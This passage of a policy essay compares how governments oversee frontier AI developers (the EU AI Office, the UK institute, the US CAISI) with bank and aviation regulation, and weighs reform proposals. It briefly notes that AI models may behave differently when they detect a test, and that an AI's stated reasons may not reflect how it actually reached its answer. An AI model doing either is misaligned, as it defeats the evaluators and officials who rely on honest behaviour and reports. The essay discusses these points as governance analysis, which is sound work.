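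To enforce the rules, the office first asks the developer for documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer has complied, or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model in the EU. Fines can reach 3 percent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

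These powers resemble bank supervision more than aircraft certification, since a developer needs no approval before release. A dangerous model could be in use for weeks before the office finishes reading about it. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice in 2025 reduce this problem by agreeing to send the office a report on a model's risks no later than the model's release. Meta declined to sign, but the law still applies to it.

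The office depends partly on outsiders for technical skill. In 2025 it offered about €9 million for contractors to help assess risks such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control. This is closer to the FAA's kind of delegation than the American audits are, because the public body chooses the evaluators and sets their tasks. It also pays them, which removes one source of pressure. The office still needs enough skilled staff of its own to recognise poor work from a contractor. Its headcount includes lawyers and policy staff, so it can't be used to tell whether the office has enough.

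### Countries that rely on other countries' testers

Most countries have no body that could test a frontier model thoroughly, although the number of institutes has grown, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Germany is planning an institute. LawAI describes a small starting group that combines the federal cybersecurity office, for security, with the network regulator, for safety. The government's original decision mainly concerned cybersecurity, but a junior minister has since suggested a broader institute. Germany can't know which specialists to hire until it settles what the institute will cover.

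Governments also share the work. Nine countries and the EU formed an international network of institutes in November 2024, and its members have since run joint tests. In a 2025 exercise, they tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, in several languages. They found that small differences in how a tester sets up an experiment can change a model's score, which is useful to know when interpreting another country's results. But the exercises were mainly meant to improve testing methods and gave no member a right to see a developer's unreleased models.

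Sharing test methods saves effort but makes evaluators somewhat less independent. The British institute gives away its testing software, Inspect, and the many other evaluators who use it may miss the same problems the institute does. Small countries might learn more by trying a few unusual tests of their own, as Canada's test pilots did on the 737 MAX.

NIST lists among CAISI's tasks guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and ensuring US dominance of international standards. CAISI's engineers may still test impartially, but foreign governments that rely on their results have reason to be careful when those results favour an American model, just as the FAA's foreign partners had reason to be careful about Boeing.

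The June ban exposed a more basic dependence, because a foreign government can't test a model that its own citizens are barred from using. Reddy treats the American measures partly as a question of AI sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the AI it depends on. British and Dutch officials were in a similar position with Iceland's banks.

### Where each body is weak

The UK AI Security Institute has skilled staff but no authority over developers. If its testers found that a model gave real help with making a biological weapon and the developer decided to release it anyway, the institute could warn ministers and the public but could not stop the release. It might also hesitate to go public, because the developer could deny it access to the next model. The New York Fed's examiners faced a milder form of this problem, since they had legal powers to fall back on.

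The EU AI Office has the authority to obtain information from developers, but its staff have to know what to ask for. A developer may hold millions of pages of records and test results, and a request for everything could produce more than a small team can review. The OCC had the power to question JPMorgan's new value-at-risk model and didn't use it. The EU office has had enforcement powers for only four months, which is too short a time to tell whether it will do better.

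In the United States, expertise and authority over AI are in different agencies. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic's two best models off the market, while its own testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran on about $10 million a year. The NSA probably has many more people who understand hacking, but its staffing is secret and its expertise may not extend to other dangers. ABC News reports that officials recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to the White House. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings, while others think the centre could gain influence and money. Both could happen, since working closer to the president may help the staff get a hearing but also make them easier to overrule.

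Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) reports a law professor's broader judgement that existing government systems are not suited to detecting AI risks or evaluating developers' safeguards. That seems fair for the US centre's budget and for access to records almost everywhere. It is too sweeping if it means that governments can't recruit good testers, because Britain has recruited some.

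Staff numbers are a poor guide to how well any of these bodies oversees developers. A body's 100 technical staff may include both people who test new models and people who do long-term research, and the testers may not have seen the version that the company later released. Experience at OpenAI counts as skill, but Kwak would also expect it to make an official more sympathetic to OpenAI's view of the risks. Two teams of equal size and ability could produce very different results if one had a week with a model and the other had three months and the model's training records.

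Records of results would be more informative. A body could publish how many serious problems its testers found before release, how many of those the developer fixed, and how many the testers missed that came to light later. Many early findings could mean good testers or a careless developer, so the misses matter most. The European Central Bank published the equivalent of the first figure in its review of banks' internal models.

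CAISI, by contrast, has stopped publishing its test results. In June, Republican senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop. By August, other members of Congress were asking why publication had stopped, and in November ABC News found that it had not resumed.

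## Arguments for and against applying these precedents to AI

AI oversight bodies are new enough that governments can redesign them fairly easily. Most redesign proposals copy an institution from finance or aviation, along with some of its weaknesses.

### Supervising developers as if they were banks

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that governments should supervise frontier AI developers roughly as they supervise banks. For example, a law could require companies to submit to supervision before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Officials would receive regular reports on each company's activities, safety measures and test results. They could also read internal documents, sit in on meetings and interview employees at any level. At first they might do little more than pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If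 they found a serious danger, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in an extreme case, revoke the company's licence.

Wills favors supervision mainly because of uncertainty. Many of the most serious AI risks are still speculative and the technology changes quickly, so detailed rules could soon be out of date. Supervisors can build up knowledge and intervene only when they see a problem. They would also learn about unannounced models that a developer uses internally, which a regulator that only reviews products before release would miss.

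His full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues that a government should use supervision only if no other kind of regulation would work, the goal is important enough to justify giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could achieve it. Wills thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions, but the last is doubtful. The OCC's examiners at JPMorgan had broadly the powers he has in mind, and they still did not challenge the bank's misleading value-at-risk model. Wills accepts that supervisors may defer to an industry that pays far better. He hopes agencies can compete for staff by offering public service and the chance to make real decisions, and the British institute's success in hiring gives this hope some support.

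Some advocates of supervision would go further and assign each developer a permanent team to monitor it continuously instead of at fixed intervals. They find finance a more instructive model than nuclear power, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at plants. Nuclear inspectors need to be near the machinery, whereas bank supervisors can do almost everything remotely. Banks also have a long history of gaming their rules, and they can get into trouble at any time, not mainly when they launch a product. AI developers may be similar, because some of the worst risks could arise before release, when a company uses its most capable model for its own AI research.

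Permanent teams are expensive, so they make sense only if accidents would be very harmful and there are few firms to watch. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest US bank holding companies. Teams of 20 for five AI developers would need 100 people and cost about $25 million a year, at $250,000 each. That is more than twice the US testing centre's current budget, but a large government could easily afford it.

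The best objection to a permanent team is that it may grow too close to the developer it oversees, as the New York Fed's examiners did to their banks. The usual protections are to rotate supervisors every few years, make them wait before they join a firm they oversaw, and have other teams compare the same practice at several firms. Rotation helps, but it loses some of the firm-specific knowledge that justified a permanent team.

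### Letting the industry pay

*Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes a self-regulatory body like FINRA, the brokerage industry's private overseer. It argues that a developer that spends longer on safety tests releases its model later, loses customers and may lose the investors who would pay for the next model. Anthropic, for example, dropped a safety commitment because it saw little sense in making promises alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". A rule that bound every developer, such as compulsory testing by outside experts before release, would reduce this disadvantage.

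Each developer would have a seat on the body's board, alongside independent directors whom a government agency would have to approve. Industry funding would let the body pay market wages rather than civil service salaries, and developers could lend researchers to the committees that write the audit rules. This would ease the shortage of expertise better than most proposals, but employees of the regulated firms would help decide how those firms are audited. The proposal's answer is that every system risks capture, and that a formal public process would be better than today's private lobbying. The process would probably be more open, but it would also give developers votes on the board, which lobbyists don't have.

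In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2019) also want industry to pay but try to keep developers out of the decisions. The government would set target outcomes and license several private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one and could switch to another. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on safety, because any that missed the targets could lose its licence. Clark and Hadfield expect the prospect of profit to attract investment in new ways of checking AI, which they think governments are bad at inventing.

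Clark worked at OpenAI at the time. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) updated the idea after he moved to Anthropic, so he has worked for two of the companies such regulators would oversee.

Both versions treat the credit rating agencies, which judge how likely bond issuers are to repay, as a warning. Investors originally paid for the ratings. In the 1930s US regulators began to write ratings into their own rules, for example by forbidding banks to buy bonds rated speculative. In the 1970s the agencies started charging the issuers, which by then needed good ratings to sell to many investors. The government shielded the approved agencies from lawsuits over inaccurate ratings, and a 2006 law barred the Securities and Exchange Commission from regulating their methods. In the 2008 crisis, the agencies cut whole classes of securities from the top grade to junk almost overnight. Clark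 and Hadfield conclude that private regulators may compete by lowering their standards if no one oversees them.

Their other warning is the 737 MAX. They blame the FAA's reliance on people whom Boeing managed, and its weak checks on such people. A government audit they cite found that an FAA inspector responsible for nearly 400 people doing delegated work reviewed the work of nine in one year. They would replace the manufacturer's own unit with an independent company, perhaps started by safety staff who leave a manufacturer. Its fees would cover part of the cost of oversight, so oversight would depend less on the government's budget.

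These warnings also apply to the proposal. A private regulator funded by developers' fees could easily fail as the rating agencies did unless the government can tell good regulation from bad. Officials can do this for self-driving cars by counting accidents. For biological weapons, Hadfield and Clark suggest licensing only testers whose work gives "high confidence" that a model resists misuse, with an expert group deciding what counts as high confidence. That group would need much of the expertise that the government was trying to get from outside. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still have to recruit experts, and that two or three developers may be too few to support competing regulators.

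Medical devices offer a more hopeful precedent. Under an international programme that became fully operational in 2017, a manufacturer can hire one approved auditor whose report satisfies regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. Officials observe some of the audits. The number of manufacturers taking part rose from 222 to 2,711 in about 19 months, and they could choose from 14 auditors. This growth suggests that manufacturers found the programme convenient, but it does not show that devices became safer, and Clark and Hadfield thought it too early to judge. The few AI developers would be unlikely to provide enough work for 14 auditors.

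### Public testing and approval before release

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing systems, mostly American, in fields such as aviation, finance and medical software, to work out which checks governments should carry out themselves. Public bodies did more of the auditing where a failure could badly harm outsiders, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and firms' claims were expensive to verify. Advanced AI has all of these features, so Stein and colleagues want public bodies to run the most safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings. Under public oversight, private firms could test models from the outside and audit developers' security and management. As a rough estimate, a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff.

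The study shows how governments divide the work but does not measure how well each arrangement works. It treats aviation as a field where public bodies are heavily involved at every stage, yet designees carry out most of the FAA's certification activities. A government that copied aviation's formal arrangement might therefore rely on AI developers almost as much as before.

*Certified Safe* (2024) describes how approval before release might work, closely following the FAA's type certificate. A developer would need permission before training a model above a threshold of computing power. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to meet each one. The regulator would then check the results and decide whether to approve the model, and on what conditions. It could also order a recall later. The main appeal is that the developer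 would have to demonstrate safety, whereas under supervision, a regulator usually has to find a problem before acting.

The proposal acknowledges several difficulties. Nobody has a complete list of requirements that would make a model safe, or reliable experiments to prove that a model meets them. A developer could falsify its results or use a model internally without permission. The computing threshold might also let dangerous models through, because smaller models are becoming more capable. By late 2023, a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) had scored higher on a widely used test than the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion.

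*Certified Safe* is less careful about aviation's record. It credits the FAA's process for American commercial aviation having only two deaths between 2010 and the paper's publication. That figure leaves out the two 737 MAX crashes, which happened abroad, and predates the January 2025 collision near Washington, which killed 67 people. Flying is still very safe, but pilots, airlines and air traffic controllers deserve much of the credit, and frontier AI has no real equivalent of them.

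### Borrowing experts, and who paid the FAA

Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap* compares five ways for a government to bring in outside expertise: staff exchanges with industry, advisory panels, public consultations, research partnerships and "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies try out products under relaxed rules. Each also gives industry a way to influence the regulator. Panels, for example, are quick and cheap to set up, but only four of the 52 members of the EU's expert group on AI were ethicists. The group dropped proposed "red lines" on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens.

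Von Knebel argues that an agency that borrows outside experts can become more dependent on them if its own staff don't learn to do the work. He would therefore use outsiders but also raise specialists' pay and fund independent technical assessments. He also suggests that regulators wait at least two years before joining a firm they oversaw, but concedes that this may put off good recruits. Bond and Glode's model supports that concern, because young regulators in the model accept lower pay partly for the career the job leads to.

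He also writes that the FAA's funding became increasingly dependent on manufacturers' fees, and that this arrangement contributed to the 737 MAX disasters. This is inconsistent with the funding records. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Civil Aviation Programs* (2018), a trust fund financed mainly by taxes on airline tickets, cargo and fuel supplied between 71.5 and 94.8 percent of the FAA's annual funding from 2013 to 2018, the period in which the agency certified the MAX. The rest came from general government revenue. The FAA's *AATF Fact Sheet 2026* (2026) puts the fund's share at 93.8 percent in 2019 and 93 percent in 2025, and the FAA's *Airport & Airway Trust Fund (AATF)* lists safety inspections among the activities the fund helps to finance. The FAA had asked to charge manufacturers for certification, but Congress had not agreed by the time of the crashes.

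The FAA depended on manufacturers for labour rather than fees, since Boeing employed the people who did the delegated checks. The 737 MAX is therefore not evidence that proposals to fund regulators with industry money would corrupt them. Fees might even have let the FAA hire more engineers and delegate less.

The rating agencies are a better warning about fees, because each issuer paid the agency that rated it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, is a milder warning. Drug companies' fees pay for a significant part of its reviews, and von Knebel reports faster approvals but more drugs withdrawn later for safety reasons. Charging all AI developers a compulsory levy, and giving them no say over who examines them, would avoid most of the rating agencies' problem but would not remove the pressure to approve quickly.

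### Testing the analogy

An FAA engineer who doubts a design can usually point to an established rule. AI regulators have few such rules, and experts disagree about what the available tests measure. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes how benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare their models, become misleading once developers aim for high scores. Regulators can't observe a model's abilities directly, so they rely on signals such as published scores, incident reports and news coverage.

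Dave and colleagues simulated a market with six developers and found that keeping benchmark details private narrowed the gap between scores and users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. They present this as a hypothesis to investigate, not a prediction.

Governments can still set numerical standards. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard under which a model must refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions it should not answer, and at most 5 percent of those it should answer. An inspector could check this with little training, but passing would prove little about dangers that the questions don't cover. Manufacturers can also build products that detect a test, as some carmakers did with emissions, and AI models may also behave differently during tests.

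The lack of settled tests weakens the case for approval more than the case for supervision, because an approval system needs a pass mark. A supervisor can ask why a developer trusts its own results and what would change its mind. Bank examiners could ask banks the same questions about their internal models, with the added advantage that actual losses eventually showed whether a model was wrong.

Speed is a harder problem for approval. The FAA takes years to certify a wholly new aircraft type, and the FDA's experts have six to ten months to review a drug application. AI developers often replace their best models within months. *Certified Safe* proposes starting the review before training begins, which would save time, but a hurried regulator will still be tempted to examine only what has changed since the last model. EASA first reviewed the 737 MAX largely this way and did not look closely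 at MCAS. In AI, a small change in training could affect behaviour that no one thought to list among the changes. Banking is the better precedent here, since supervisors don't approve each change in a bank's portfolio.

Aviation regulators also get much more evidence from use than AI regulators do. American airlines operate more than ten million flights a year, so even rare faults tend to show up. AI models often fail in small ways, such as inventing facts or obeying malicious requests, and developers can learn from these failures. Severe accidents have been far rarer, and a clean record is weak evidence of safety. If every new model carried a 1 percent risk of disaster, there would still be about a 60 percent chance of 50 releases without one. This is a particular problem for Hadfield and Clark's proposal, because it requires the government to judge private regulators by results.

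The small number of developers makes close supervision practical, but it limits one of the best tools of bank supervision, comparison across many firms. A bank's low estimate of default risk stands out when a supervisor can compare it with estimates from dozens of other banks. With only five developers, an unusual safety result could mean that one of them is careless or that its model is different. Running identical tests on every model would help a little.

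A government may also hesitate to punish an AI developer whose models it uses or which it regards as a national asset. In this respect AI resembles aviation more than banking. The United States has one manufacturer of large airliners, Boeing, and the US regulator was the last of the five major authorities to ground Boeing's 737 MAX.

### Using AI to oversee AI

Regulators might narrow the expertise gap by using AI themselves. Automated checking is already routine in parts of finance. FINRA uses software to look for market manipulation in reports of securities trades, which are too numerous for people to read. Hadfield and Clark recall that in 2014 Haldane, by then the Bank of England's chief economist, described a "dream" of regulators tracking the global flow of money in close to real time. Such systems work best on standardised data, but newer AI models can also read emails, test logs and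 design documents, so a small team could search millions of pages it would never have had time to read. Tarullo hopes for something similar in bank supervision.

AI tools would mostly make up for a shortage of staff, and partly for a shortage of skill. They cannot read what a firm withholds or make an official's superiors act on a warning. Developers have the same tools, often before anyone else. An agency might have to use a developer's own model to inspect that developer, much as aviation regulators relied on Boeing's employees. It could avoid the worst of this conflict of interest by using a competitor's model, or one it can run on its own computers.

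Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, compares handing decisions to AI with the way legislatures and courts have long had to control expert agencies that know more than they do and may drift from their purpose. Caputo uses US administrative law, the rules that govern those agencies, to suggest when officials could safely delegate to AI.

The task given to the AI should be specific and limited, and a clear principle should guide how the AI does it. Some subjects, such as the military use of autonomous AI, may need to stay with people or under their close direction. The AI should have to give reasons and follow a set procedure, so that someone who can't judge the answer can at least check how the AI reached it. It should also have to consider comments from the public and respond to them.

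One of Caputo's examples is the threshold at which a model needs a comprehensive risk evaluation. An AI could do the research and propose a figure, while an accountable person might still make the final decision. Another example is how to divide a developer's limited testing effort among possible dangers. An AI could plan this but would have to explain its choices, and a person would have to approve any very large shift in effort.

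Human approval of an AI's work could easily become a formality. The FAA staff who skimmed designees' reports in 1980 could in principle follow the engineers' work, but an official who cannot follow an AI's analysis has the same reasons to approve it as the weak regulator in Hakenes and Schnabel's model. Requiring reasons helps only if they are the real ones. Courts require agencies to give their real reasons, but an AI's written explanation may not describe what produced its answer. Caputo, who calls the analysis preliminary, hopes that researchers will learn to read models' internal workings well enough to give more assurance than people now have about human agencies. In the meantime, an agency could plant known faults in sample records and count how many its tools find.

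### The case that expertise is not the main problem

A sceptic could object that all these proposals overrate the importance of regulators' knowledge. Canada's test pilots asked good questions about the 737 MAX, but their authority approved the plane before those questions were resolved. Supervisors had identified many problems at Silicon Valley Bank that were still unresolved when it failed. On this view, officials act when politicians and senior managers support them, and a government that wants its companies to win a technological race will not do so. Hadfield and Clark admit that their model "cannot fix a lack of political will", and say the United States may be unwilling or unable to restrain its developers.

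The history of drug regulation, which *Certified Safe* recounts, supports the sceptic. In 1937 an American company sold a medicine that contained a poison used as antifreeze. The company had tested the medicine's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. Congress had been considering a drug safety law for some time, but passed one only after the medicine killed more than 100 people. Chemists already knew how to test for poison, so what was missing was a law requiring companies to do it.

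However, political will without expertise is also dangerous. The US government had the will to force Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market in June 2026, but outsiders still can't tell whether it had good technical reasons. Expertise can also strengthen an official's position, because superiors can dismiss a vague worry more easily than a specific defect. The European Central Bank's inspectors had both expertise and authority, and they made banks correct models that national supervisors had approved despite having the authority to reject them. The sceptic is therefore right that expertise is not enough, but the banking evidence does not suggest that governments can do without it.

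Another objection is that heavy oversight protects dominant companies. Large developers can spread the cost of lawyers, auditors and tests over far more revenue than a newcomer can. Von Knebel gives the example of the credit rating agencies, which lobbied for an official status that was hard for competitors to obtain. An industry-run body could be worse, because existing developers would sit on the board that set the conditions for new ones. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that approval might be too expensive for small firms and mentions subsidies as a remedy.

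A threshold based on computing power would spare most small companies, because only those that spent heavily on training would cross it. According to *Certified Safe*, the most capable models already cost more than $100 million to train in 2024, so even a $5 million review would have added less than 5 percent. Delay could do more damage than the fee. An established developer can keep selling its previous model while it waits for approval, whereas a newcomer may have nothing else to sell.

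Sceptics can also point out that some large developers have asked for regulation. *Certified Safe* cites Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who told the US Senate in 2023 that his company supported licensing requirements with risk assessments before release. He may have wanted to keep competitors out or been worried about the risks. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, his support alone would not prove capture.
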